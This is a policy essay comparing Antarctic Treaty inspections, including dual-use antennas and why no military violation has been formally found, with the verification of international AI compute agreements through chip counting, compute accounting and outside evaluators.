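When the station opened, the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, reported that some analysts saw a greater potential security risk to Australia while others were less worried. Its article gives no technical evidence for either view. *Krill, space and the race for the seventh continent*, published by the Polish think tank OSW in October 2026, concluded that Chinese research facilities play an important role in China's space rivalry with the United States. A facility can have that strategic value without breaking the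 Antarctic Treaty.

China's foreign ministry said at the opening that Qinling "will contribute to humanity's scientific understanding of the Antarctic". It also spoke of scientific cooperation with other countries and of peace and sustainable development, but only in general terms, and it did not discuss the antennas. The Chinese embassy later said that China follows the treaty, but was no more specific. Neither statement includes anything an outsider could test, such as a list of the satellites the station contacts.

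An inspector could test some of the allegation on site:

| Question | What a visit could settle | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of antenna is it? | Its size, its design and whether it can follow a moving satellite | Little, if inspectors can enter the dome |
| Which frequencies does it use? | The range of the installed equipment, and the signals it handles during the visit | Whether staff change the receiver or its settings later |
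| Which satellites does it contact? | Those that pass over during the visit | Contacts at other times, unless staff share the logs |
| Who operates it? | The number of staff, their duties and their stated employers | Whether anyone is concealing a military post |
| Who uses the data? | The equipment that sends the data out, and its stated destination | Who receives copies in China |

To answer even the easier questions, the team would need a radio engineer, enough time to watch several satellites pass, and staff willing to show their logs. If inspectors found equipment suited only to a known civilian satellite, the allegation would be much weaker. A receiver covering a wide range of frequencies would not settle the matter, because both scientists and intelligence agencies use them.

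The last question in the table is the hardest to answer, because a research institute in China can pass the data to the armed forces without changing anything at Qinling. Press and McGee mention critics who say that inspections cannot detect dual-use technology, but decline to debate the point. The critics are right about later use of the data, but they go too far if they mean that inspectors could not find or identify the equipment.

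Telescopes raise the same difficulty, because some that are built to study faint stars can also track satellites, and an inspector would need the observing records to know how the operators had used one. CSIS says telescopes deserve more attention, as do any future submarine cables and the ground equipment of satellite navigation systems. Its list covers the American GPS and the European Galileo as well as the Russian and Chinese systems. Stricter inspection of Chinese antennas would therefore invite similar questions about American ones.

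The Lowy Institute article recommends reviewing the inspection checklists. New questions about frequencies, operating schedules and the destination of data would let inspectors compare different countries' antennas consistently. Staff could still decline to answer, but a refusal at one station would be more noticeable if most others had replied.

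## Why no military violation has been formally found

Apparently no government has ever stated in an Antarctic inspection report that another state broke the treaty's bans on military activity (Article I) or nuclear explosions (Article V). *Antarctic Security and Adequacy of Legal Regulations* (Szpak, 2025), a review of the treaty's rules and the academic literature on them, reports that inspectors had discovered no violations. CSIS quotes the American team that visited the Ross Sea in 2020 as having "found no violations of Treaty provisions reserving Antarctica solely for peaceful purposes" at the stations it saw.

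No inspecting state has openly accused another of a military violation, though a confidential protest between governments would leave no public trace. The lack of accusations needs a separate explanation from the lack of a formal finding, because any inspecting state can accuse another, but a formal finding requires a body with authority over both.

### Allegations from researchers and journalists

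People outside the inspections have been more willing to make accusations. Szpak, citing the political scientist Anne-Marie Brady, describes two Chinese cases. In the 2007–08 season, specialists from the People's Liberation Army helped build a pier at Zhongshan station and a high-frequency radar that could reportedly interfere with American satellites in polar orbit. In 2013–14, an army logistics expert reportedly supported BeiDou-2, a generation of China's satellite navigation system. According to Szpak, China acknowledged this work publicly at home but left the military role out of its reports to other treaty members.

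If this account is right, China failed to give the notice of military personnel that Article VII requires. That alone would not mean China broke Article I, because soldiers may legally build a pier for a research station, and scientists use high-frequency radars to study the upper atmosphere. American and Russian inspectors visited Zhongshan together in December 2012, almost five years after that season, and American inspectors returned in January 2026. Neither government appears to have called the radar or the pier a violation.

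Szpak also cites a 2022 article by Klaus Dodds and Mathieu Boulègue for the suspicion that Russia's ground stations for satellite navigation serve military purposes such as missile tracking. No inspecting state seems to have endorsed this suspicion.

Norway, an American ally, has answered a similar charge. The Swedish magazine FiB reports claims by the journalist Bård Wormdal about the satellite station at Troll, Norway's Antarctic base. The Norwegian foreign ministry denied that Norway was leading a militarisation of Antarctica with the United States. It said that the station was civilian and complied with the treaty, and that the treaty does not forbid downloading civilian data, such as maps and weather, even if armed forces can also use it.

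The ministry's answer is more useful than a general denial because other governments can adopt its legal position. By the same standard, a Chinese antenna that receives weather data would be legal even if the Chinese navy used the forecasts. A Western government that accused China on those grounds alone would have to explain why Troll was different.

None of these allegations appears to have become a formal dispute under the treaty.

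### No authority to rule

The treaty created no court or enforcement agency. A state would have to rely instead on two articles, both included in the treaty text in Gesetzblatt der DDR (1975), East Germany's law gazette. The first, Article X, obliges each member to "exert appropriate efforts", consistent with the United Nations Charter, so that nobody acts against the treaty's principles or purposes in Antarctica. This gives a member grounds to protest or apply pressure, but no procedure for deciding who is right.

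Article XI covers disputes over what the treaty means or how it applies. The states involved must consult each other and may choose negotiation, inquiry, mediation, conciliation, arbitration or a court. If they cannot settle the dispute, it goes to the International Court of Justice only "with the consent, in each case, of all parties to the dispute". A government accused of hiding a military installation can therefore keep the case out of court by withholding its consent. It would still have to seek a peaceful settlement, but Article XI sets no deadline.

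Article VIII similarly requires states in a dispute over jurisdiction to "immediately consult together" to find a solution they can all accept (FCDO, 1961).

The Consultative Meeting can recommend measures on the peaceful use of Antarctica, so it could in principle adopt a text naming a violator. But it decides by consensus, so an accused consultative party could block the text. A party without a vote, such as Belarus, could not block it, but a friendly consultative party could do so on its behalf. The treaty's secretariat has only administrative functions. The UN Security Council could take up a threat to peace in Antarctica, but its five permanent members, all of them consultative parties, each have a veto.

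Szpak reports that after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the 2022 Consultative Meeting in Berlin departed from consensus and adopted its final report by majority vote for the first time. But the report is a record of the proceedings, and adopting it this way does not empower a majority to rule that a state broke the treaty.

Governments have resisted much smaller steps towards accountability than a formal finding of a military violation. In 2014, according to *Failing to learn from inspections*, nine countries led by the United Kingdom drew general conclusions from ten years of inspection reports and proposed some follow-up. Several of their suggestions were mundane, such as installing fire alarms and sharing internet bandwidth. Some parties objected that the proposals treated inspectors' recommendations as more than advice, and that compulsory reporting on follow-up would infringe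 national sovereignty. Almost the only proposal to survive was that the secretariat archive inspection reports so that users could search them by station. Governments that reject a duty to report on such routine matters would be unlikely to accept an outside ruling on whether their antennas have a military purpose.

Norway raised the problem again in a 2017 discussion, which the Netherlands, Republic of Korea and United States summarised. It suggested treating treaty breaches separately from ordinary recommendations, and thought a formal process for reviewing follow-up could be useful for breaches. The three governments recommended only that the Meeting discuss how inspected states might respond to findings. The treaty also has no penalties, a subject that *Inspections in Antarctica* raised in 1971.

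These gaps fully explain why no formal finding exists, but they do much less to explain why inspectors have made no accusations. Argentina described the recommendations in an inspection report as one party's opinion, and a state can publish its opinion without anyone's consent. The American inspectors of 2020 judged compliance with the rules on peaceful use for themselves and reported no violations. They could have reported one in the same way. If the lack of a judge were the main obstacle, there should be a series of published accusations that the Consultative Meeting failed to resolve, but there appear to be none.

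### How much Article I allows

Part of the reason is the wording of Article I. When inspectors find soldiers at a station, their presence is usually legal, as it was at the Italian and South Korean stations the Americans inspected in 2020. Some governments openly declare their military support. According to Szpak, Brazil, India and Peru all disclosed military personnel in their reports for 2024–25, although many governments leave those entries blank.

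Szpak argues that without a definition of "military measures", the parties struggle to decide whether a dual-use activity breaks the treaty. It is unsettled, for example, whether a station may send command signals to satellites that control weapons. The station would hold no weapons and might employ no soldiers, yet it would be part of a weapons system. An inspector who recognised the equipment might still hesitate to call it a violation.

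CSIS reads Article I more strictly. It treats "any measures of a military nature" as only one example of the non-peaceful uses that the article forbids, and bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests as only three examples of such measures. The vague wording therefore helps an accuser as well as a defendant. A state could argue that a satellite link was not a peaceful use without having to prove that the station was a military base.

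Norway has applied the peaceful-use rule to its own station. Frontier India's *Amid hidden militarization charges, Norway rejects Svalbard satellite station's military use* mentions an American company that could not get permission to use the Troll satellite station, which may serve only peaceful purposes. Norway would have had little reason to refuse the company if only something as blatant as a fortress could violate Article I. The refusal also shows that a government can enforce the treaty against itself without an inspector, so that no violation occurs.

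The treaty's permissive wording can explain why inspectors have not cited soldiers, aircraft and many antennas as violations, but not why they have cited no missile launchers or gun positions, which no plausible reading would allow. If inspectors had been finding such weapons and excusing them, their reports should describe the weapons and defend them as support for science. The American team of 2020 reported no weapons, military equipment or explosives at any of the three stations.

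### Purposes that inspectors cannot see

*Antarctic Inspection Checklists*, a guideline for observers, describes the purpose of an inspection as "to verify through observation". An inspector who sees a radar can confirm that it exists but will struggle to establish why a government paid for it. At Zhongshan in 2012, an inspector could have seen the radar and accepted the explanation that it was for atmospheric research. That explanation could have been true even if the army had helped with construction and hoped to benefit.

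*Antarctica Strategic Competition's Next Frozen Frontier*, which considers what the US Department of Defense may have to do in the region, warns that increased activity could make it harder to determine whether a country's presence is consistent with peaceful use. It says more inspections might then become necessary. More visits would help inspectors check new buildings, but they would learn little from another brief look at the same radar.

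The alleged Chinese cases also show that outsiders can learn something about the purpose of activities at a station. The information about military personnel came from material that China published at home. An inspecting state could take such material to the station and ask who built the radar and who received its data. A clear answer might remove the suspicion, and if the answer was false, the inspectors would have something specific to report.

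A leaked document or opened archive could strongly support this explanation by proving that inspectors had visited a station without recognising a military programme operating there. No such case has been publicly confirmed. The Zhongshan radar is the nearest candidate, but the available account does not establish that anyone used it for a military purpose. The explanation correctly describes what inspectors can miss, but it remains unproven that they have missed a military programme.

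### Courtesy and the wish to keep the peace

Inspectors also have reasons to hold back. In 1964 the American team was instructed to preserve good relations with its hosts, and later teams have depended on the stations they inspected for beds and helicopters. The Republic of Korea observed in 2016 that Antarctic inspections conventionally aim to promote compliance and uphold the spirit of the treaty, unlike inspections that presume some violation. Teams with that aim may look for violations less aggressively than teams that expect to find them.

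*Peace vs. compliance in Antarctica* (Tamm 2018), an article on inspections and the environment, contrasts the aims of peace and compliance. The two can conflict. Strict compliance would require an inspector to report every breach, however awkward, while a government that puts peace first might raise concerns about a questionable antenna privately and leave it out of the published report.

The Lowy Institute writes that inspections can assure states of one another's "reasonable compliance", a standard that allows small lapses. A government that values this assurance may not want to damage it by pursuing a doubtful case, though it would have strong reason to pursue a serious one.

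A Russian voyage planned for 2020 shows how little governments may say. According to McGee and Shibata, Russia meant to send the nuclear-powered ship *Sevmorput* to Antarctica with building materials for Vostok station. As far as the public record shows, no country had used a nuclear-powered ship there under the treaty before. Mechanical trouble ended the voyage. McGee and Shibata found no public record of an environmental assessment for it, and neither the Consultative Meeting nor its environmental committee commented on the omission in 2021.

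Governments may have stayed silent for reasons other than courtesy. The 2020 meetings were cancelled because of the pandemic, and by the following year the ship had already turned back. In any case, a nuclear-powered ship does not breach Article V. The episode shows that governments can let an obvious question about nuclear safety pass without comment, but it does not show that they have kept quiet about a military violation.

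The main argument against courtesy as a general explanation is that some inspecting states were rivals of the states they inspected. During the Cold War the United States had much to gain from exposing a weapon at a Soviet station, and in January 2026 it announced that its inspectors were looking for prohibited military activities. CSIS also notes that inspecting states made their findings public from the start, so a government that kept silent about a serious breach would have had to publish a report it knew to be misleading. A government might do that for an ally that had failed to declare a few soldiers, but it is much harder to believe that the United States would have done it to hide a Soviet missile.

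### Few reasons to build a base

States may simply have complied with the bans because breaking them would gain little. A garrison in Antarctica would be far from most of the places armies fight over and hard to supply through ice and darkness. A country that wanted nuclear missiles in the far south could put them on submarines, which may legally cross the Southern Ocean and are much harder to find than a base. Szpak repeats a 2012 assessment by Alan Hemmings and other specialists that the region presents no significant conventional security threats.

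Conflict in Antarctica has been rare since the treaty. Szpak, citing Dodds, recounts that in the 1940s Argentina, Chile and the United Kingdom took hostile actions there, including dismantling one another's stations. Nobody has recorded anything similar recently. Argentina and the United Kingdom have overlapping claims on the Antarctic Peninsula, but they fought the 1982 Falklands War outside the treaty area. Dodds concludes that the treaty's ability to contain a conflict inside its own area remains largely untested, because no such conflict has begun.

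Hidden bases at the stations inspectors cannot easily reach would be strong evidence against this explanation. Satellites now photograph those places too, and nobody appears to have published an image of a fortification or a missile site. Because satellite images come from outside the inspection system, this absence is a partly independent reason to think that the large, visible violations feared in 1959 have not happened.

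Satellites have also weakened the argument by giving Antarctica a military value it lacked when the treaty's negotiators were worrying about missile bases. According to Szpak, a Chinese polar policy report from 2012–13 acknowledged the value of the polar regions for precision missile targeting and wider satellite coverage. A government could pursue these uses without a garrison, by placing a receiver among scientific instruments, where inspectors are least able to judge what they see.

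### Stations that inspectors rarely reach

Inspectors may also have missed violations because they visited some stations repeatedly and others never. Szpak counts 22 stations that have never been inspected, although some of them are inactive. Russia's Bellingshausen has been inspected most often, 15 times, followed by Uruguay's Artigas and China's Great Wall with 12 inspections each, Poland's Arctowski with 11 and Brazil's Comandante Ferraz with 10. All five are on King George Island.

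If rare visits fully explained the lack of formal findings, frequently visited stations should have produced at least some accusations. Inspectors have visited Bellingshausen and Great Wall a combined 27 times without publicly reporting a military violation. This is good evidence against a conspicuous and lasting breach at either station, but much weaker evidence about the rest of the Russian and Chinese programmes.

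Advance notice could help explain why inspectors have found no small violations, but not why they have found no large ones, since nobody could dismantle a concrete gun position in a day or two.

### A worked example

A calculation with invented inputs shows how much a clean record should reassure an outsider. Suppose that a station has a breach lasting ten years, and that inspectors visit at random times, once every 11 years on average, the rough figure for Antarctica as a whole. A visiting team has a 30% chance of spotting the breach if the operators have hidden it well, and a 95% chance if it is obvious.

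In ten years the station can expect 10 ÷ 11, or about 0.91, visits. Multiplying by 0.3 gives 0.27 expected visits that expose the hidden breach. When visits arrive at random, the chance of no such visit is e (about 2.718) raised to the power of minus that number:

chance of discovery = 1 − e^(−0.3 × 10/11) ≈ 24%

The same formula with 0.95 gives about 58% for the obvious breach. Even inspectors who never missed anything would discover only about 60% of ten-year breaches, because about 40% of stations would not be visited in that time.

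Suppose an outsider begins with a 10% suspicion that the station has a breach. Of 1,000 stations like it, 100 would have one and 900 would not. If the breaches are well hidden, inspectors would expose 24 of them within ten years and miss 76. That leaves 976 stations with no discovery, 76 of them in breach, so the suspicion falls only to 7.8%. If the breaches are obvious, about 42 of the 942 stations with no discovery would be in breach, and the suspicion falls to 4.5%.

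| | Hidden breach | Obvious breach |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one visit exposes it (invented) | 30% | 95% |
| Chance of discovery in ten years | 24% | 58% |
| Suspicion at the start (invented) | 10% | 10% |
| Suspicion after ten years without a discovery | 7.8% | 4.5% |
| Suspicion after one visit that finds nothing | 7.2% | 0.6% |

The last row compares a single inspection that finds nothing with ten years in which no breach is discovered. The inspection nearly eliminates suspicion of an obvious breach. The ten years are much less reassuring, because inspectors may never have visited. The difference is small for a hidden breach, which inspectors would probably miss even if they did visit.

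The chance of discovery depends heavily on how often inspectors visit. At the pace of the six seasons to 2025/26, about one visit every 60 years, the chance over ten years would drop to about 5% for the hidden breach and 15% for the obvious one. At a station inspected every four years, the chances would be about 53% and 91%.

The formula probably overstates the chance of discovering a hidden breach, because it assumes that each new team has an independent 30% chance of finding it. If one team misses a disguised receiver because the treaty gives it no right to read the station's logs, the next team will probably miss it for the same reason. In the extreme case, inspectors would recognise 30% of such breaches on any visit and never recognise the other 70%. The chance of discovery in ten years would then be about 18%, and no number of visits would raise it above 30%.

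A large programme would be easier to detect. If a state hid the same kind of breach at five stations, and inspectors visited each one independently, the chance of discovering at least one breach in ten years would be about 74%. Finding one would also give other governments a reason to inspect the other stations. The clean record is therefore better evidence against widespread militarisation than against a single concealed installation.

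### The effect of expecting a visit

The example assumes that inspections don't affect the 10% suspicion. But a government that expects inspectors may decide not to break the rules. The US Navy reduced the cipher equipment on its Antarctic ships in 1961, before any foreign inspector had come aboard. The equipment was not a violation, but the Navy's decision shows that the prospect of an inspection can change what a state takes to Antarctica.

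Even a modest chance of exposure may be enough to deter a violation. Suppose a government gains a fixed benefit from a breach and suffers a fixed loss if inspectors expose it. With a 24% chance of discovery, the breach stops being worthwhile once the loss is a little over four times the benefit, and with a 58% chance, once it is about 1.7 times the benefit. For an Antarctic military base, the benefit is small. The loss could include a diplomatic crisis, closer scrutiny of every other station the country runs, and damage to a treaty that protects its own position on the continent.

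Inspections are a weaker deterrent against military use of a dual-use antenna. The military benefit could be considerable, the chance of exposure is low, and a government under suspicion could plausibly say the equipment was for science. Inspectors would deter this kind of breach more effectively if they could see the antenna's records as well as the antenna.

Deterrence is hard to measure because a deterred violation leaves no record. The gap in inspections from February 2020 to December 2023 might provide a test, since an increase in undeclared military work during those years would suggest that inspections had deterred it before. But researchers would need to know what stations were doing during the gap, and the declarations that might have shown this were often missing.

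## What open access could verify at an AI data centre

A team with Antarctic inspection rights could enter every room of an AI data centre and question the staff. It could confirm the site's location and size and estimate how many chips it holds, but it could learn much less about what the chips are doing, because permitted and forbidden computing look the same to someone looking at the racks.

### What the building holds

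An AI data centre is a warehouse of specialised chips. Researchers often measure its capacity in "H100-equivalents", after a widely used Nvidia chip. Technicians mount the chips in servers, commonly eight to each, and stack the servers in racks. Fast network links let thousands of chips work on one task. The electricity the chips use turns into heat, which chillers or cooling towers carry away. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts and fit in roughly 2,000 square metres, less than a third of a football pitch.

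The chips are used mainly for training and inference. Training builds a model by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. A large model has hundreds of billions or even trillions of weights. Inference means running a finished model, for example to answer users' questions. Developers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes.

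The finished weights are a computer file. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

Claims about a data centre therefore fall into three groups, according to how much a visit can settle:

| What it takes to check | Claims | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A walk-through is largely enough | Location, size, power supply, number of chips, visible military staff | Inspectors can see or count these things |
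| Records, chip-level measurement or a lasting presence | How much computing a training run used; which model ran | The work leaves little visible trace and can change within hours |
| Hardly any visit is enough | What people will use a model for | They can copy the weights and run them elsewhere |

### What a walk-through can settle

Location is the easiest claim to check because the inspectors are at the site. Transformers, cables and cooling equipment show how much power the site can take, and the power supply limits how many chips can run at once. A site with a 10-megawatt supply could not run 100,000 H100s at once.

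Inspectors could count people in uniform and ask the others who employs them. As in Antarctica, they would struggle to identify an officer in civilian clothes. Knowing who works there would also prove little about peaceful use, because a civilian company can run models for an army, and any soldiers present might be guarding a data centre used for medical research.

Counting chips takes more preparation. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) sets out a procedure for American officials or accredited auditors to check that exported chips have stayed where they should. The company first hands over its export licence, a plan of the racks, a list of serial numbers and the names of the staff who will guide the visit. The inspectors then compare the serial numbers on a random sample of chips with the list, and take photographs marked with the time and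 place. Without a reliable list, they can count the chips they see but cannot tell whether any are missing.

An American indictment from 2026 shows how a company might deceive such a team. Prosecutors allege that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle chips to China. Avellar and Grunewald write that the scheme used non-working replica servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, in place of equipment that had already gone. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check the identity of their guides, look for tampered labels and confirm that the equipment works. A stronger test is to have a powered-on chip prove its identity with a secret cryptographic key stored inside it.

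Physical inspections need no new technology. Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that international inspectors could start counting chips immediately if governments let them in. The inspectors could also leave cameras to help ensure that the declared chips stay in the building.

### Checking 300 chips

Inspectors do not have to examine every chip. Suppose that an operator has declared a large stock, and that 1% of the chips are missing or fake. A randomly chosen chip then has a 99% chance of being genuine. The chance that 300 randomly chosen chips are all genuine is 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, or about 5%. The inspectors would therefore have about a 95% chance of finding at least one bad chip:

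chance of discovery = 1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

The calculation assumes that inspectors choose each chip separately and recognise every fake they examine. The table relaxes each assumption in turn. In the third column, inspectors recognise only half the fakes they examine. In the last, the operator has replaced whole servers of eight chips, as in the alleged Super Micro scheme, and inspectors check every chip in 38 servers, or 304 chips.

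| Share of stock missing or fake | 300 separate chips, every fake recognised | 300 separate chips, half the fakes recognised | 38 whole servers, every fake recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 86% |
| 1% | 95% | 78% | 32% |
| 0.5% | 78% | 53% | 17% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 14% | 4% |

The fall from 95% to 32% is the most important result for an inspector. Chips in the same server do not provide independent evidence if the operator swaps whole servers, so the team should sample one chip from each of 300 servers. At five minutes a chip, three people could do that in a long working day. The operator must not learn in advance which chips will be sampled, or staff could move genuine chips to the chosen racks.

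A small percentage can also be a large number of chips. One per cent of 10,000 chips is 100, but one per cent of a million is 10,000, enough to fill another data centre. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) points out that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. Inspectors would need to check about 30,000 chips to have a 95 per cent chance of discovering that 100 were missing from a million.

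Some checks on a chip's location do not require a visit. Avellar and Grunewald propose that officials pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate. Another method times how quickly a chip answers a message from a trusted server. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so a very fast reply means the chip is close. Owners can interfere by routing messages along a slower path or an unusually fast one. Researchers have built a basic version of this timing check for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own.

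Inspectors who confirm that all 300 chips are genuine still have not learned what the chips are running. This is the main difference from a polar station, where finding no launcher or gun position is direct evidence about something the Antarctic Treaty forbids. Chips are supposed to be in a data centre, and a rule on peaceful use would forbid only some of the things they can do. Counting them is therefore more like counting dual-use antennas, which does not show what the antennas are used for.

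Inspectors could easily verify that hardware is not in use, since a server room without power is about as easy to judge as an empty patch of Antarctic ice. Under the arrangements that Koopmanschap and Barten consider sufficient, operators switch off any hardware whose work inspectors cannot verify, and the inspectors keep checking that it stays off.

### Chips that nobody has declared

Inspectors who sample a declared stock also can't detect undeclared chips in another building. Koopmanschap and Barten think an agreement is likely to fail first at hidden sites. Of the eight sets of proposals they examined for verifying AI agreements, seven include on-site inspectors. Six include challenge inspections, in which a party demands access to a place it suspects, but a state can only demand access to a building it knows about.

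Satellites can find the largest sites. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that level, though the sample was tiny. Cooling equipment explains much of the difference, because a row of cooling towers looks odd on a small building. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 can fit inside a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. Intelligence agencies may be much better than the program at finding sites, but owners could also make sites harder to find by disguising them. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

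Sales records narrow the search. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has traced the owners of 15.7 million of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips made so far. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. That would still be enough for 100 sites with 10,000 chips each.

Antarctica is much easier to search, because a new building stands out on the ice. Inspectors may also go anywhere on the continent, so a state cannot legally keep them out of a station by leaving it off its list. An AI agreement that opened only declared data centres would lack that protection. Avellar and Grunewald note that the International Atomic Energy Agency's early reliance on routine visits to facilities contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. The agency later began to assess each country's nuclear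 activities as a whole.

### Measuring the work

The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 shows what inspectors might have to verify inside a declared site. It is meant to prevent the premature development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Groups of chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s would be legal only in monitored facilities.

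A rough calculation shows how quickly a large site could break the upper limit. An H100 can carry out about 10^15 operations a second in the kind of arithmetic common in training. Suppose that a training run achieves 40% of that speed. On 10,000 chips, the time needed is:

10^24 ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 250,000 seconds, or about 2.9 days

A forbidden training run could start and finish within a week of inspectors leaving, so even monthly visits would leave plenty of time to train a model and delete the evidence. At an Antarctic station, by contrast, a runway or a fortification would still be there when the next team arrived.

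The same arithmetic explains the 16-chip rule. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but only 18 days to reach 10^22.

Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting" as a way to cover the time between visits. The operator keeps a register of what every chip does, inspectors check that the register is correct, and the operator then shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. A run of 10^24 FLOP would take about 700,000 of them, just under 10%. At a site with 100,000 chips, the same run would take less than 1%. The register would therefore have to be almost complete, and inspectors would have to trust nearly all of it.

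Inspectors could test the register by repeating part of the declared work and checking whether the results match. They would need the operator's code and data, so both sides must trust that the computers used for this won't leak them. Scher and Thiergart call such a facility "a tall order". Measuring power use would be less intrusive, but they think a well-resourced state could probably disguise one kind of work as another.

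They are more hopeful about limiting the network. Groups of chips training a model together have to exchange gradients, the corrections to the model's weights. This takes huge amounts of data, while sending text answers to users takes very little. Inspectors could therefore let 128 chips communicate freely with each other but restrict the group's link to the outside, without seeing any code. The restriction would hamper training across many groups, but one group could still train alone. At the speed assumed above, 128 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about seven and a half months, so inspectors enforcing the draft agreement's limits would need smaller groups or further checks.

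*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the same boundary for a different purpose. Equipment on the link between a data centre's clusters and the outside world would record evidence of the traffic, which would later be used to test the operator's account of the computing. This would let inspectors watch one connection instead of thousands of chips. Someone must still compare the raw evidence with the rules, and the method does not address undeclared computers.

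Inspectors would also find it hard to tell which model ran, because an operator could show them a harmless model and use another. Some Nvidia chips have a sealed area that can be set to run only code both sides have approved. In principle, code running there could confirm that the weights being tested are the same as those in use. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. They add that the science of testing models is at an early stage, so inspectors could have the right model and still be unable to tell what it can do.

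### What is not yet feasible

The studies disagree about how much of this governments could do now. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues rate whether states could verify several kinds of agreement today and after five years of serious effort. They rate rules on computing in data centres "no" today and "yes" after five years. Over the same period, the rating for detecting and responding to AI emergencies goes from "no" to "maybe", and the rating for AI-enabled weapons goes only from "very limited" to "limited".

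The plan for data centres has two main parts. Engineers would design and install hardware whose only purpose is to verify what the chips do. States would also build a data centre, checked by all sides, where computers could analyse the evidence without revealing secrets. Neither part resembles an Antarctic inspection, and inspectors would mainly have to confirm that the verification hardware was genuine and that nobody had bypassed it.

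Scher and colleagues are more optimistic. They believe their draft agreement would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it today, although they acknowledge that the political will does not exist. They say remote checking is in its early stages and doubt it would work if inspectors did not know where the chips were. They would therefore begin by giving inspectors ongoing physical access to the chips, and rely on less intrusive devices only once those exist.

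These positions are closer than they look. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use the chips for secret work, and that verification must protect those secrets. The draft agreement allows inspections even though they might leak sensitive information. Scher and Thiergart say that physical access can often replace technology that does not yet exist. Open access could therefore make verification possible years earlier, but it would sacrifice secrecy, which is the main reason rivals might refuse it.

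Scher and Thiergart nevertheless found that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research first. They favoured a secure processor attached to an AI chip, which could compare the chip's memory with the work its operator had declared. They thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes site inspections as deployable now but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. It also cites a four-level scale for AI audits whose highest level combines short-notice visits, tests on dismantled hardware and continuous monitoring for deception. The researchers behind the scale do not consider that level feasible yet.

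The three main proposals share an author, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem. Koopmanschap and Barten, who work elsewhere, also think verification inside monitored sites is technically achievable. But they did not analyse legal or commercial obstacles, or how the United States and China would check each other.

Delay would make verification harder. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. If that continued for five years, the period Harack and colleagues allow for preparation, a model that now takes 10^24 FLOP would take about 4 × 10^21. That is below the level at which the draft agreement requires any monitoring, and 16 H100s could train it in about a week. The draft would therefore restrict some AI research as well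 as large training runs. A right to enter buildings would do little to verify the restriction on research. States would rely on intelligence, whistleblowers and interviews with the thousands or tens of thousands of people able to do such research.

### What happens to a finished model

A visit is least useful for establishing how people will use a model. A hospital can use a model to summarise medical records, and an army can use the same weights to summarise intelligence reports, without any change at the data centre. The army's staff need not be on site, since they can send their requests from another country. An inspector might recognise a military purpose by reading those requests, but doing so would expose users' private data.

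An operator could also copy the model to another site. A ten-gigabit link could send a two-terabyte file in about half an hour. Inspectors who watched the original data centre constantly would learn nothing about the copy. Scher and Thiergart suggest securing a data centre so tightly that the weights cannot leave, and then monitoring it closely. This could work for a new model if the protection was in place before training began, but it could not recover a copy already taken.

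Avellar and Grunewald's ratings follow a similar pattern, although they concern American export controls. The two rate on-site inspections "high" for establishing where chips are. They rate audits of how much computing a cloud company supplies to its customers "medium", and checks of a customer's declared use against its line of business "low". A pharmaceutical company that rents chips may well be using them to design drugs, but its line of business doesn't prove that it is.

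Weapons are even harder to check, because an army can run a finished model on a vehicle or aircraft far from any data centre. Inspectors would then have to examine the weapon itself. Harack and colleagues expect this to remain politically difficult even with the most suitable methods.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In late 2026 two American AI companies gave outsiders time inside and access to internal records, both of which Antarctic inspectors lack. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company cannot veto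 their conclusions, but it can require them to remove some sensitive information.

Three weeks later, METR published its first findings under a high-access arrangement. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

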